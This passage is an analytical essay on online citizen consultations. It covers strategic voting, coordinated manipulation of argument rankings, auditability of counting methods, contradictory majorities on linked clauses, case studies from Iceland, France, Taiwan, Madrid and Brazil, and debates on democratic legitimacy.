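In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that a participant can sometimes get a result they like better by submitting a false ranking. This is true of every rule that chooses one winner from rankings without making random choices, as long as at least three proposals could win and no one participant always gets their way.

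In the earlier example with one hundred participants, B wins the Borda count by 112 points to A's 97. Thirty-six people rank the proposals C > A > B, so B is their last choice. If 16 of them pretend that A is their favourite, A gains 16 points and beats B by 113 to 112.

Insincere voting can also backfire. Another 16 people rank the proposals A > B > C. If they try to help A by putting B last, B falls to 96 points, but C, their last choice, rises to 107 and wins. Strategic voting requires a good idea of how others will vote, so a convener can make it harder by hiding the running totals until voting closes.

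The theorem shows that opportunities for manipulation exist, but not how often people use them, and there is little evidence from consultations about how often they do. Baumeister and colleagues mention a US scheme for allocating telescope time that was open to strategic manipulation, but this finding concerns the rule, not how astronomers behaved.

We also can't tell from published ballots alone whether people voted strategically. Half of Wieliczka's voters chose a single project. Under Equal Shares, voters may do this to save their share of the budget for a favourite, but someone who liked only one project would cast the same ballot. A convener could learn more by privately asking a random sample of voters which projects they liked and comparing the answers with their ballots.

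### Coordinated groups

Under some voting rules, people who agree to vote the same way can get far more than their share without cheating. According to Baumeister and colleagues, some cities adopted Equal Shares because well-coordinated groups had captured a large part of the budget under the greedy rule.

Groups can also influence what other participants see. Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) tested this in *Rules Before Oracles* with 1,000 simulated participants, who voted for or against a motion after seeing up to twenty arguments from each side. Voters endorsed an argument when they voted, and could write new arguments or link an argument to one it supported or rebutted. The software ranked each argument by its own endorsements plus half those of every argument it linked to.

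Attackers can fill the twenty places by writing many near-identical arguments and linking each to a popular one. In the paper's example about night buses, an argument with 4 endorsements supports one that has 46, so it scores 4 + 23 = 27. As a defence, Syed and colleagues multiply the credit from each link by the number of people who asserted it and divide by the number who have voted on that side. If one of the 96 supporters of night buses asserted the link, it adds 0.24 points instead of 23.

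They measured the share of the distinct reasons submitted so far on each side that appeared among the arguments a participant saw.

| Attackers' share of participants | Ranking with the defence | Ranking without it | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| 25% | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

The paper's abstract gives different figures, 0.44 and 0.34, for the ranking under attack, which don't match its detailed results for a 25% coalition.

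Random selection did best over the full list because attackers can't raise an argument's chances by endorsing it, but it puts the arguments in no useful order. With 25% attackers, the first five arguments covered about 32% of the reasons under the ranking with the defence and 19% under random selection. A convener who expects people to read only a few arguments might therefore prefer the ranking.

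Most of the harm came from repetition. When the attackers wrote just as many arguments but varied their reasons, the ranking with the defence still covered 0.75. Closer coordination didn't help them either. Groups of 50 attackers who signed the same links got more credit per link, but they produced only 10 arguments in total instead of 250, and coverage recovered to 0.76.

The attack affected participants unevenly, which the averages do not show. With 15% attackers, average coverage was 0.52, but 58% of participants saw fewer than half of the reasons on at least one side.

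Syed and colleagues stress that simulated participants are not evidence of how real people behave. In this simulation, participants never changed their opinions in response to what they read, and each attacker had one verified account. The defence counts distinct names, so without identity checks a few people could get round it by posing as a quarter of the participants.

### Which results an outsider can recompute

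The data that outsiders need differ from rule to rule.

| Method | Data needed to repeat it | Can an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | Approvals for each proposal | Yes |
| Borda count, Copeland's rule | Totals for each pair of proposals | Yes |
| Kemeny's rule | Totals for each pair of proposals | Yes for a shortlist, often impractical for a long list |
| Proportional approval voting | Individual ballots | Yes, and a spreadsheet can check the fairness of the list |
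| Method of Equal Shares | Individual ballots and project costs | Yes, with the exact version of the rule |
| Random pairwise questions | Every question and answer | The tally, but not proof of the winner |
| Polis opinion groups | Votes, their order and the software version | Not reliably |
| Statements by a language model | All inputs, the model and its settings | Only with access to the same model |

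Outsiders can check the ranking from the totals, but they need the individual ballots to check the totals themselves. Publishing ballots reduces privacy even when they carry no names. Twenty yes-or-no votes can form more than a million patterns, so among a few thousand participants almost every ballot will be unique. Someone who knows a few of a neighbour's votes might be able to pick out that neighbour's ballot and see the rest. A vote buyer could also ask a seller to vote in an unusual pattern on minor proposals, then look for it in the published file to check how the seller voted on the rest. A convener can give the ballots to independent auditors instead, but the public then has to trust the auditors.

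The choice of what each participant sees also needs checking. Syed and colleagues propose seven tests for it, which an auditor can apply to the software:

1. Running the selection twice on the same data gives the same list.
2. Changing an unrelated proposal doesn't change a proposal's score.
3. Swapping the authors' names doesn't change the ranking.
4. Replacing every text with a code number doesn't change the ranking.
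5. An archive lets the auditor rebuild any list that a participant saw.
6. Each score breaks down into parts that anyone can trace to public data.
7. Participants can adjust the weights for themselves.

Polis draws proposals at random, and its public files don't record which ones each participant saw, so it fails the first and fifth tests. It could pass both by publishing the random numbers behind each draw.

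Syed and colleagues treat the tests as conditions for a binding process, so they reject any method that fails them, however well it performs. The fourth test is the most debatable. In their own simulation, a selector given perfect labels for the reasons in each argument covered every reason even under the heaviest attack. Real software would not have perfect labels, and the selector succeeded partly by showing arguments that few people had endorsed. Still, a convener who expects many rewritten copies may have good reason to let software or moderators read the texts, provided that each decision is published and authors can contest it.

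### Whether participants understand the explanation

Publishing a calculation, as Wieliczka's report did, lets experts find mistakes, but most voters won't work through it. Software can now present an Equal Shares count more accessibly. *Municipal PB in Warsaw*, a template for a results website, shows the count one round at a time. For each winning project, it gives the cost and effective vote count, with charts showing which other projects the project's supporters also chose and how much voting power those projects lost.

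There is little evidence that such pages help. Barely half of the people surveyed in Aarau said they understood the rule, and some of them may have been mistaken. A better test would show voters a popular project that lost and ask them to explain why it lost. Conveners could try this with a few dozen residents early enough to rewrite the explanation before the vote.

The comment totals on Regulations.gov show the risk of relying on published explanations. The site explained how it counted, but to find the explanation readers had to click on "more details", then on the FAQ page, and then on the right question. Haddad and Marcum learned how the count worked only because somebody told them, and reporters at several news outlets accepted the total without question.

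## Turning the results into law

Participants usually vote on the clauses of a law one at a time, but the clauses depend on one another. Even a count that everyone trusts can therefore leave lawmakers with clauses that can't all be in force at once.

### Majorities that contradict each other

Suppose a consultation on off-road routes asks participants to accept or reject three clauses:

- X: Routes may cross private land without the owner's consent.
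- Y: The state pays owners whose land a route crosses without their consent.
- Z: The law leads to no new public spending.

Three groups of equal size vote as follows.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | yes | yes | no |
| Second group | yes | no | yes |
| Third group | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

The first group wants the routes and is willing to pay for them. The second wants the routes without the payments. The third thinks the state should pay any owner it overrules, but doesn't want it to overrule anyone, so it expects no cost. Each view is consistent, and two thirds of participants support each clause, but a law with all three clauses would require the state to pay landowners and forbid it to spend the money.

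Researchers in judgment aggregation, the branch of social choice theory that studies votes on logically connected statements, call this the discursive dilemma. It can't happen with only two clauses, because any two majorities share at least one participant, who would have had to accept both sides of the contradiction. According to LSE's *Paradoxes*, it becomes possible once the agenda includes three or more statements that can't all be true together but could be if any one of them were removed. The statements "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A" form such a set, so Condorcet's majority cycles are a special case of the dilemma.

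List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no systematic procedure can solve this problem of inconsistency in general. Dietrich (2012), in *Judgment Aggregation and the Discursive Dilemma*, explains that most such theorems assume the result on each clause depends only on the votes on that clause. A convener who wants a consistent law therefore has to let votes on some clauses overrule a majority on another. Dropping the assumption removes protection against some kinds of strategic voting and agenda manipulation.

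### Choosing clauses that fit together

Dietrich describes several families of rules for doing this, and they treat the example differently.

A premise-based rule accepts the majority view on the clauses that serve as reasons and derives the rest from them. If X and Y are the premises, the state has to spend money, whatever the majority thinks of Z. Some political philosophers favour this approach because citizens can contest a decision more easily when the state gives reasons for it. But someone has to choose the premises. A finance ministry would probably start with Z, and then either X or Y would have to be rejected.

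A sequential rule takes the clauses in order of priority and skips any that earlier results have already settled. In the example, whoever sets the order chooses the law, because voting on X and Y first rules out Z, voting on X and Z first rules out Y, and voting on Y and Z first rules out X.

A third option is to raise the threshold. Everyone with a consistent view rejects at least one of the three clauses, so at least a third of participants must reject the least popular one. If every clause needs more than two thirds of the votes, the three can't all pass. But in the example none of them would pass, and the threshold has to rise with the number of clauses it takes to produce a contradiction. If it takes ten, each needs more than 90%.

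A distance-based rule chooses the consistent set of clauses that contradicts the fewest individual votes. Kemeny's rule applies the same idea to rankings. With three equal groups, the rule produces a three-way tie. If the groups instead make up 40, 35 and 25 of 100 participants, X has 75 votes, Y has 65 and Z has 60. A law with X and Y but not Z contradicts 120 votes, compared with 130 for X and Z and 150 for Y and Z, so the rule drops Z.

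The convener can get the same answer from the totals alone by subtracting each clause's no votes from its yes votes and choosing the compatible set with the highest sum. The margins are 50 for X, 30 for Y and 20 for Z, so X and Y win with 80. This makes the rule practical for a consultation, because a fair sample of votes on each clause is enough and nobody has to vote on them all. But somebody has to list which clauses contradict each other, and that person can influence the result. The selected law also spends public money against the wishes of 60 of the 100 participants.

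### Proportional rules for linked clauses

All of these methods can leave a minority with nothing. Chingoma, Grandi and Novaro (2024), in *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions*, ask whether a group with a third of the participants can expect to decide about a third of the clauses when some combinations are impossible. It often can't. For example, if a law must include exactly one of two clauses and the public splits evenly between them, each half seems to deserve to decide on one clause, but any possible law gives one half everything it asked for and the other half nothing.

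Their solution is to count a group's complaint only if the group can point to a better law that is possible. Its members must agree with each other on some clauses that the result decides the other way, and switching exactly those clauses must produce a consistent law. If such a group is large enough to deserve a certain number of decisions, the law must match at least one member's views on that many clauses.

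In the example with three equal groups, each group deserves one decision out of three. A law with X and Y but not Z passes the test, because the second group gets its way on X and the third on Y. A law with X alone fails, because it goes against the third group on every clause, and adding Y would give that group one of its positions without creating a contradiction. All three laws that adopt two clauses pass, so the convener needs another reason to prefer one.

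Chingoma and colleagues show that a law meeting their standard is certain to exist only for restricted kinds of agenda. For a broader class, adapted versions of existing rules, including the Method of Equal Shares, come close to meeting the standard. The paper also gives an algorithm that finds every group with a valid complaint, but its running time grows with the square of the number of possible laws. This is manageable with three yes-or-no clauses, which allow at most eight laws, but thirty clauses can allow a billion.

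They allow a participant's votes to be inconsistent, which suits consultations well. People may vote before anyone knows which combinations of clauses are legal or affordable, and some will approve clauses that conflict. But the work is theoretical, and no government is known to have written a law from citizens' votes using a proportional rule for linked clauses or any of Dietrich's rules for contradictory majorities.

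### Linked proposals on a real ballot

Ballots from a California election show what can happen when citizens vote separately on related measures. In November 1990, Californians voted on 28 statewide propositions. *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, examines three environmental propositions using the individual ballots of almost 1.7 million people in Los Angeles County. One would restrict logging and borrow money to buy redwood forests, another would borrow for water projects, and the third would borrow for parks.

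The forest and parks measures won in the county, and the water measure lost narrowly. That combination was consistent, since a state can fund parks without funding water projects, but only 5.9% of voters had chosen it. About 26% had voted yes on all three measures, and 25% had voted no on all three.

Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) report in *The paradox of multiple elections* that no voter was on the winning side of all 28 propositions. This is less surprising given that 28 yes-or-no questions allow about 268 million combinations of votes.

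A yes-or-no vote on each clause also can't express a condition. A landowner who would accept routes without consent only if the state pays for them would have to guess the result of the payment vote before voting on routes. Brams and colleagues would instead let people vote on complete packages, by approving as many as they like or by ranking them. They think people can rank about eight packages at most, which is enough to cover three clauses. Ten linked clauses would produce 1,024 packages, so officials would have to choose a few for the ballot, which would give them considerable control over the outcome.

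### Five consultations and their legal effect

Governments have mostly avoided the logical problem by letting officials or an elected council write the text. The table compares five well-known cases.

| Case | Participants | How votes were combined | Who decided | What entered the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland, draft constitution, 2011–2013 | 204 people made 311 proposals | No count of votes on the proposals | A council of 25 wrote the draft; parliament had the last word | 29 proposals changed the draft, which did not become law |
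| France, Digital Republic bill, 2015 | About 21,000 registered | Vote totals, which determined who got a reply | Ministers, then parliament | 90 changes to the bill's articles and five new articles |
| Taiwan, ride-sharing, from 2015 | Nearly 2,000 on Polis | Agreement across opinion groups | Ministries and the legislature | Rules for app-based taxis |
| Madrid, city platform, 2015–2019 | Enough to make 27,309 proposals | Support from 1% of citizens, then a public poll | Voters in the poll | Number of measures not established |
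| Brazil, participatory national plan, 2023 | No reliable figure for the plan itself | Not established | The government and Congress | Not established |

No voting rule from computational social choice selected the content of the law in any of the four cases with a known method. Madrid and France used simple counts, and in France the count decided only which proposals the government had to answer. Taiwan used Polis's statistical measure of agreement as guidance for officials. Iceland used a proportional voting rule, but only to elect the people who wrote the draft. Officials or drafters chose the text freely in Iceland, France and Taiwan, as they would have in Finland. Rules such as Equal Shares have produced binding decisions only on public budgets.

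### Iceland's draft constitution

After Iceland's banks collapsed in 2008, protesters demanded political reform. In November 2010, voters elected a 25-member assembly from 522 candidates by single transferable vote, a ranked method that gives groups of voters seats roughly in proportion to their size. The Supreme Court annulled the election over problems with the ballots and voting booths, so parliament appointed the winners, replacing one who declined.

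From April to July 2011, this Constitutional Council published successive drafts online and invited proposals. Hudson (2017), in *Does Public Participation Really Matter?*, compared each draft with the next and looked for changes that matched a specific earlier proposal. Of the 311 proposals from Icelanders, 29 (9.3%) matched a change. One participant asked for a right to internet access on 21 June, and the council added it three days later. Another then suggested that access should be uncensored, and the next draft called it "unrestricted".

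The council never adopted a participant's exact wording, so Hudson had to judge whether a change matched a proposal in substance. A matching change could also have had another cause. Several council members confirmed the list was reasonable, although they had an interest in showing that they had listened. The method may also miss proposals that influenced the discussion without leading to a particular edit.

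The participants were far from representative of the country. Nine people, all men, submitted 24% of the proposals. The council also had recommendations from a forum of 950 people, most of them randomly selected, and these mostly ended up in the draft. *When public participation matters* compares the council's text with drafts by experts and finds that participation made a modest difference on some crucial points. But the council also differed from the experts in that voters had elected its members and most weren't specialists.

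In a non-binding referendum in October 2012, 66.9% of voters approved the draft, with turnout of about 50%. Changing the constitution required approval by two successive parliaments with an election in between. Parliament never held a separate vote on the bill before the April 2013 election, which brought parties opposed to it back to power. The draft was still unratified when Hudson wrote about it in 2017.

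### France's Digital Republic bill

France's government gathered more than 4,000 contributions before it drafted its bill, according to the preamble from the Assemblée nationale. An advisory council on digital policy summarized them and made recommendations in June 2015. The online consultation that autumn was therefore the second round, and participants were responding to a text that already reflected some outside opinion.

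Open Government Partnership's *Digital Republic Bill* reports 21,130 registered contributors, while Innovation in Politics Awards' *Collaborative and Transparent Drafting of the Digital Republic Bill* reports 21,330. Participants could vote for or against each article and each other's proposals, or mark themselves as neutral. Activity was concentrated on a few proposals and contributors.

The government made 90 changes to the bill's articles and added five new ones. These equal about 1% of the 8,500 contributions, but this figure isn't comparable with Iceland's 9.3% because the contributions also include arguments for and against proposals. The free-software proposal that the government rejected had come third in the voting, according to *French "Digital Republic" Public Consultation* (2015) by April, the free-software association that submitted the proposal. April's members had every reason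 to mobilize, so the high rank may reflect their organization more than the views of the wider public. The changes that participants prompted reached Parliament as part of the government's own text, and Parliament passed the bill in 2016.

The government also published the consultation data, which let researchers and activists study how interest groups had taken part. An outsider can compare the vote totals with the bill, as Hudson did with Iceland's drafts, but can't tell which changes officials would have made anyway.

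### Taiwan and the claim of 26 laws

In Taiwan's ride-sharing consultation, the affected parties met to discuss the points that drew agreement across Polis groups. According to nishio's notes on the case, *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, the government promised in advance to adopt each point or explain why it couldn't. Audrey Tang, a former minister who promoted the programme, says the resulting regulation lets any company apply to the transport ministry to run taxis that aren't painted yellow and use an app like Uber's, which shows passengers the driver's name and licence plate.

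The dispute continued after the consultation. In December 2016, Taiwan's legislature raised the maximum fine for unlicensed ride-sharing to NT$25 million, which Uber called a "rushed decision, taken without consultation" (Fortune, 2016). From December 2019, rental companies that offered taxi services with Uber drivers faced fines of NT$9,000 to NT$90,000 (Taipei Times, 2019). The ministry encouraged the drivers to take the taxi exam and join the new type of service. The consultation probably helped create a legal route for app-based taxis, but lawmakers decided separately how much to pressure drivers to use it.

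Supporters often say that vTaiwan contributed to 26 pieces of legislation and involved more than 200,000 people. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, whose authors worked with vTaiwan, gives both figures without a source. The Living Library's *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* repeats them and makes the stronger claim that participants helped craft the 26 laws. No known independent study lists all 26 and traces what the consultations changed in each.

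The figures also fit poorly with the consultations whose size is known. If 200,000 people had taken part in 26 consultations, the average would be about 7,700, nearly four times the number in the ride-sharing case. The December 2024 consultation on AI had 104 online voters. The 200,000 figure may include website visitors or count the same people repeatedly, and "contributed to" could mean anything from a new clause to a single meeting.

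Democracy Technologies, a news site on digital participation, credits the programme with shaping rules on electric scooters and financial technology, but also quotes a policymaker who called it "a tiger without teeth". The Living Library reports a similar complaint, that legislators "don't take it seriously" because the programme's recommendations don't bind the government. Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, which Tang co-wrote, attributes the platform's decline to the effort each case required, its narrow range of topics and the government's lack of a duty to respond. Tang had a stake in the platform's reputation, so this criticism carries more weight than praise from the same source would.

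### Madrid and Brazil

Madrid's rule was the strongest on paper, because a proposal with enough support went to a binding vote. But a proposal needed support from 1% of citizens, which was hard to get on a platform with 27,309 proposals. For all of them to qualify, the average citizen would have had to support 273. If the average citizen supported one, at most 100 could qualify, even if the others received no support. Such a threshold favours proposals with a campaign behind them or a good position on the screen, and most participants' proposals will lead to nothing. The number of proposals submitted therefore measures activity on the platform, not its effect on the city's rules.

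Brazil's plan may be the largest of the five. The four-year plan is a law, which the government drafts and Congress passes, so citizens' priorities could enter legislation without a separate bill. Janssens and Van De Putte cite more than 3.5 million registered Decidim users in Brazil, but some of them may have joined for another purpose or never voted. To judge the plan's legal effect, a reader would need the number of people who voted, the method for choosing among their proposals, and a list of which programmes in the plan match the winning proposals. Without that list, a large turnout would be evidence that citizens were interested, but not that they influenced the plan.

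### When governments act on proposals

The best evidence on which proposals succeed comes from Iceland. Hudson found that proposals about rights were about 16 percentage points more likely to change the draft than those about political institutions. Drafters can usually add a right without touching the rest of the text, but changing the electoral system helps some groups, hurts others, and requires edits elsewhere. Proposals that more council members commented on also did slightly better, though members may have commented because they were already interested. Proposals from organizations did no better than those from individuals. Only 29 proposals succeeded, so the analysis could easily have missed smaller effects.

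Hudson summarizes a study of Egypt's 2012 constitution, which found that drafters were less likely to change articles with more likes and more likely to change those with more dislikes. In Egypt, too, articles on rights changed more often in response to the public. The votes may have influenced the drafters, or the public may have disliked articles that the drafters already considered weak.

In *The Veil of Participation*, Hudson (2021) compares Iceland with Brazil's constitution of 1988 and South Africa's of 1996, and argues that the strength of political parties is the key factor in how much public proposals shape a constitution. Strong parties arrive with their own programmes and have little room for outside proposals. Iceland's council had no parties, and its members needed public support because the court had annulled their election. One member told Hudson that there was "really no cost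 in considering sensible suggestions".

The number of proposals is another possible explanation. Iceland's 25 council members had about 12 proposals each to read. South Africans sent in 15,292 and Brazilians sent in 72,719, far too many for the drafters to treat in the same way. Three countries are too few to separate the effect of parties from the effect of volume.

Iceland's draft may also have failed because parties were absent from the process, so none had a stake in getting it through parliament. In France, the minister who ran the consultation belonged to the government that took the bill to parliament, and it became law the following year. In Finland, as in Iceland, an election came before any reform. These cases suggest that a convener should consult when a bill already has a sponsor and enough time to pass before the next election, even though participants will then have less freedom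 to change it.

It is easier to get a government to commit to answering proposals than to adopting them. France promised written answers to the most popular proposals, and Taiwan's government promised to explain why it rejected any point of agreement on ride-sharing. These promises did not force officials to accept proposals, but they made proposals harder to ignore. Such a promise works best if the convener makes it before the consultation opens, because participants then know what their effort can achieve.

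Participants also need to know how their input was used. Most cannot tell whether it had any effect, according to *The impact of public participation in constitution making*, so a consultation can raise support for a text that drafters never changed. A convener can prevent this by publishing every draft with a table that links each leading proposal to the clause it changed or the reason it was rejected. If a proposal lost because it conflicted with a more popular one, the table should name the conflicting clause and give the votes for both.

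## Whether the outcome is democratically legitimate

Suppose a ministry turns the ten winning proposals from a consultation into a bill and publishes a table explaining each choice. A resident who never visited the website could still ask why the votes of a few thousand strangers should count for so much. Philosophers treat this as a question of normative legitimacy, which an outcome has if it deserves authority even over people who disagree with it. Perceived legitimacy is whether people believe it deserves that authority.

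People may accept a consultation that doesn't deserve authority, or reject one that does. A government that rigs a count and hides the evidence may win wide acceptance, and a group that loses a fair count may refuse to accept it. Surveys of public acceptance therefore can't prove that a consultation deserves authority, and a convener can't infer from a sound argument for its authority that residents will go along with the result.

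### The people who turn up

A voting rule's guarantees cover only the people who vote, so the outcome can still be unfair to the wider public. Suppose landowners make up 20% of the public but only 5% of the participants in a consultation on off-road routes. If everyone voted and the landowners were united, they would be entitled to two of the ten places on a shortlist. With only 5% of the participants, they are entitled to none.

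Online consultations can attract a narrow group. In Finland, over 90% of participants were educated male professionals, Aitamurto and Landemore reported in *Policy & Internet*. But online consultations can also bring in people who would not attend a public meeting. *Do online consultations make citizens more satisfied with local democracy?* (*Policy & Internet*, 2024) describes three German municipalities that asked residents online for proposals about cycling routes. Almost half of the nearly 600 participants who answered a survey afterwards would not have joined in person. These additional participants may still differ from the wider public.

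Aitamurto and Landemore defend self-selection when the purpose is to gather knowledge, because a random draw shuts out most people, while an open website lets in anyone who knows something relevant and cares enough to write. This is a good reason to let anyone submit proposals, since a report of a dangerous crossing is equally useful whoever sends it, but it doesn't justify treating vote totals as public opinion. Support of 60% among participants is evidence of 60% support among the public only if the two groups hold similar views.

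The convener could weight the votes so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. If 90% of 308 evaluators are men, each woman's vote would have to count nine times as much as each man's. The weighted result would be only about as precise as a random sample of 111 people, because half of it would depend on about 31 women. Weighting also can't correct for traits that nobody measured. If the women who take part are mostly snowmobile riders, multiplying their votes by nine overstates how much Finnish women like snowmobiles.

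### Drawing participants by lot

A convener can instead choose voters at random, but a small sample can also misrepresent the public. If the public favours a proposal by 52% to 48%, a random panel of 150 people will have a majority against it about 28% of the time. With 1,000 people, this falls to about 10%. A panel can therefore settle a question only when public opinion is lopsided.

Most people who receive an invitation decline. In Winterthur, 37 of 300 accepted. Organizers usually respond by setting quotas for traits such as sex and age, then picking a panel of volunteers that meets them all. Some ways of picking may leave certain volunteers with almost no chance of a place. In 2021 Flanigan and colleagues published an algorithm that makes the smallest chance as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on.

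Suppose a panel of two must have one woman and one man, and one person under 40 and one over. The volunteers are one younger woman, one older man, three older women and three younger men. The younger woman can serve only with the older man, which makes one valid panel. The older women and younger men can form nine others. If the organizers pick one of these ten panels with equal probability, the younger woman and the older man each have a 10% chance of serving, while everyone else has a 30% chance. The algorithm would give the first panel a 25% chance and divide the other 75% equally among the nine, so each volunteer has a 25% chance.

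This makes the lottery as fair as possible among volunteers, but the panel still lacks the people who refused to take part. Quotas can match the panel to the public on age or education, but not on willingness to spend a weekend on politics.

A process can also combine open and random participation. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* (2026) reports that about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states met three times and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations in November. Others could submit proposals online. This way, anyone can suggest an idea, but its campaigners can't determine the outcome by turning up in large numbers.

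The Commission says the recommendations will inform its work, so it treats them as advice. That weakens the objection to self-selection, because participants who only advise don't make decisions for anyone else. But advice can still be powerful if officials usually follow it, or if they quote it only when it supports their views.

### Arrow's theorem and Riker's argument

Even if every citizen voted, some political theorists would deny that the result expressed what the public wants. The political scientist William Riker made the best-known case for this in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). Riker used "populism" to mean the view that laws should express the will of the people. His argument against it starts from Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem.

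Arrow considered rules that turn participants' rankings into one collective ranking. With three or more options, no rule can meet all four of these conditions:

- It gives a ranking whatever the participants' own rankings are.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how participants order those two.
- No single participant always gets their way.

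The Borda count fails the third condition. In the earlier example with one hundred participants, B beats A only because C is also on the list. Pairwise majority voting meets the last three conditions but fails the first, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which is a cycle, not a ranking. According to *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026), every rule that meets the last three conditions must produce a cycle for some set of rankings. Arrow's theorem therefore generalizes the paradox that Condorcet found in majority voting.

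Riker goes further than the theorem and argues that the winner is partly a product of the voting rule. Different rules can pick different winners from the same votes, and since every rule has a defect, nobody can show that one of them reveals the people's true will. The order of voting also matters when majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. An official who wants A to win can put B against C first and then B against A. An official who wants C can start with A against B. Riker concluded that voting is useful mainly for removing bad officials, not for finding out what the public wants.

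The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* describes a general problem with combining many people's preferences into one. But the theorem shows only that each rule must fail for some set of rankings. It doesn't show that the rules usually disagree, or that any result is as good as any other. If 90% of participants rank a proposal first, practically every reasonable rule will choose it.

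### How often majorities form a cycle

Riker's critics, above all the political theorist Gerry Mackie, answer that cycles are rare in practice. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025), the most extensive test, supports them. It used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which 424,413 people rated up to nine parties or candidates. Barbaro and Kurella converted the ratings into rankings and compared every pair of parties or candidates. They found a cycle in only one election, Peru's 2011 presidential vote, and it disappeared when they weighted the survey to correct for under-represented groups of voters.

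Parties are an easy case, however, because voters know them and can often place them on a line from left to right. If everyone has a favourite point on such a line and likes options less the further they are from it, a Condorcet winner always exists. Proposals about riverfronts, bus routes and farmers' markets don't fit on a single line, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) examines a more mixed collection of rankings, including Formula 1 seasons and the Tour de France. In 86% of the cases, one option beat all the others. Among rankings of cities, only 37% had such a winner, and another 28% had a city that tied at least one contest and lost none. In the remaining 35%, every city lost to some other city, so the majorities must have formed a cycle.

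The number of options also matters. If a large group ranked options at random, there would be no Condorcet winner about 9% of the time with three options, 25% with five and 49% with ten. Real preferences are much more orderly than random rankings, as they were on the Finnish topics, but those topics had few options.

Approval votes can't produce a cycle if everyone votes on every proposal. The people who approve X but not Y outnumber those who approve Y but not X exactly when X has more approvals than Y, so pairwise majorities follow the approval count. This doesn't answer Riker's objection, because the winner can still depend on how many proposals each person chooses to approve, as it did in the example with one hundred participants.

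Ingham (2013) describes another common reply, that discussion can prevent cycles. People who talk may still disagree about the answer but come to agree on what the choice is about, such as how much to restrict traffic. Their rankings then fit a single scale more closely. List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean found this shift in deliberative polls, where random samples of citizens discuss an issue, and it was larger on issues that had received little public attention. The Finnish evaluation came after months of discussion and produced few cycles, but nobody ranked the proposals beforehand, so it is unknown whether discussion reduced the number of cycles.

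Ingham (2018) argues in *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory* that Riker's critics miss the point even if cycles never occur. Anyone who holds that laws are legitimate because they express the people's will needs an account of what that will is. The account has to work for any preferences citizens might have, not only their current ones, and Arrow's theorem shows that no account can meet all four of Arrow's conditions.

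Ingham's argument is a strong objection to the claim that a consultation has uncovered the will of the people, but a much weaker objection to the more modest claim that the convener announced a reasonable rule in advance, applied it to everybody's votes and followed the result. Barbaro and Kurella mention that some writers even see an advantage in cycles, because a minority that loses now can hope to be part of a different majority later.

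### Counting votes and giving reasons

Many theorists of democracy hold that a decision has authority over the losing side only if the winners have given reasons the losers could consider. According to Enríquez and colleagues, deliberation differs from adding up preferences in that people reflect, justify their views to one another, and may change their minds.

Voting on short statements involves little reflection, exchange of reasons or revision of views. On a typical first visit to Polis, a participant spends about eight seconds on each vote. A proposal may contain a reason, but nobody can reply to it directly. Few participants come back, so a change of mind is unlikely to show up in the data.

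Grossi defends such platforms. Participants submit proposals and vote on them, the software shows everyone a summary of the results, and people respond with new proposals. Grossi compares this software to a parliament's rules of order, because both govern who contributes what and when. On this view, the group as a whole deliberates over several weeks, even if each person does very little. The defence is convincing only if people take part in more than one round, which most Polis participants don't.

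Websites with comment threads come closer to the ideal. Aitamurto and Landemore call the slow, scattered and mostly anonymous exchanges they observed in Finland "crowdsourced deliberation". But few people may join in. On another Finnish site, where citizens develop proposals for parliament, only 7% of the users surveyed had joined discussions to help write one.

Citizens' assemblies can reason well, but they are small, usually 50 to 200 people according to Enríquez and colleagues. Public comment periods can draw millions, but most people state their views without answering anyone else's. A convener can get some of the benefits of both by letting thousands vote on short proposals and then giving the leading ones to a smaller group that has to discuss them, as Taiwan did with ride-sharing. The smaller group should publish its reasons, because participants who voted for a proposal it dropped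 would otherwise have to trust its decision without knowing why it was made.

A decision can draw authority from treating citizens as equals as well as from their reasoning. Grossi starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl's idea that a democracy should respond to the preferences of its citizens, considered as political equals. Counting every vote equally treats participants as equals, even if they have hardly thought about the question. That may be enough for choosing a playground, but probably not for changing who can refuse a route across private land.

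### Landemore and Lafont on citizen lawmakers

Hélène Landemore, who helped design the Finnish consultation, thinks citizens could take over much of the work that elected politicians do now, rather than only being consulted. In *Open Democracy* (2020), Landemore argues that political equality requires equal access to power and that elections don't provide it, because campaigns favour people with money, confidence and connections. A lottery gives everyone the same chance to make law, and an open website lets anyone join. Landemore also expects a varied group of ordinary people to make better decisions than a more uniform elite, because its members know different things.

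The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that letting a citizens' panel decide requires "blind deference" from everyone else. Panel members hear evidence and change their minds, so by the end they may no longer think like the public they came from. People outside the panel can't know what they would have concluded had they taken part, or whether the panel shares their interests and values. They also can't vote the panel out. For Lafont, accepting the panel's decision under these conditions means giving up self-government, even if the decision is good.

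Landemore's side can reply that citizens already defer to parliaments, courts and central banks, whose reasoning few of them follow. But voters choose members of parliament after hearing what they stand for and can replace them at the next election, while a citizens' panel that dissolves after three meetings never stands for election.

Anyone who dislikes the result of an open consultation could have taken part, but this is a weaker argument for its legitimacy than it seems. Only about one in twenty of Warren County's residents participated in the Bowling Green consultation, although it was unusually successful. People have to hear about a consultation and have time for it, and nobody can keep up with every website on which a government asks for opinions. People may stay silent out of trust or indifference, but also because they were at work.

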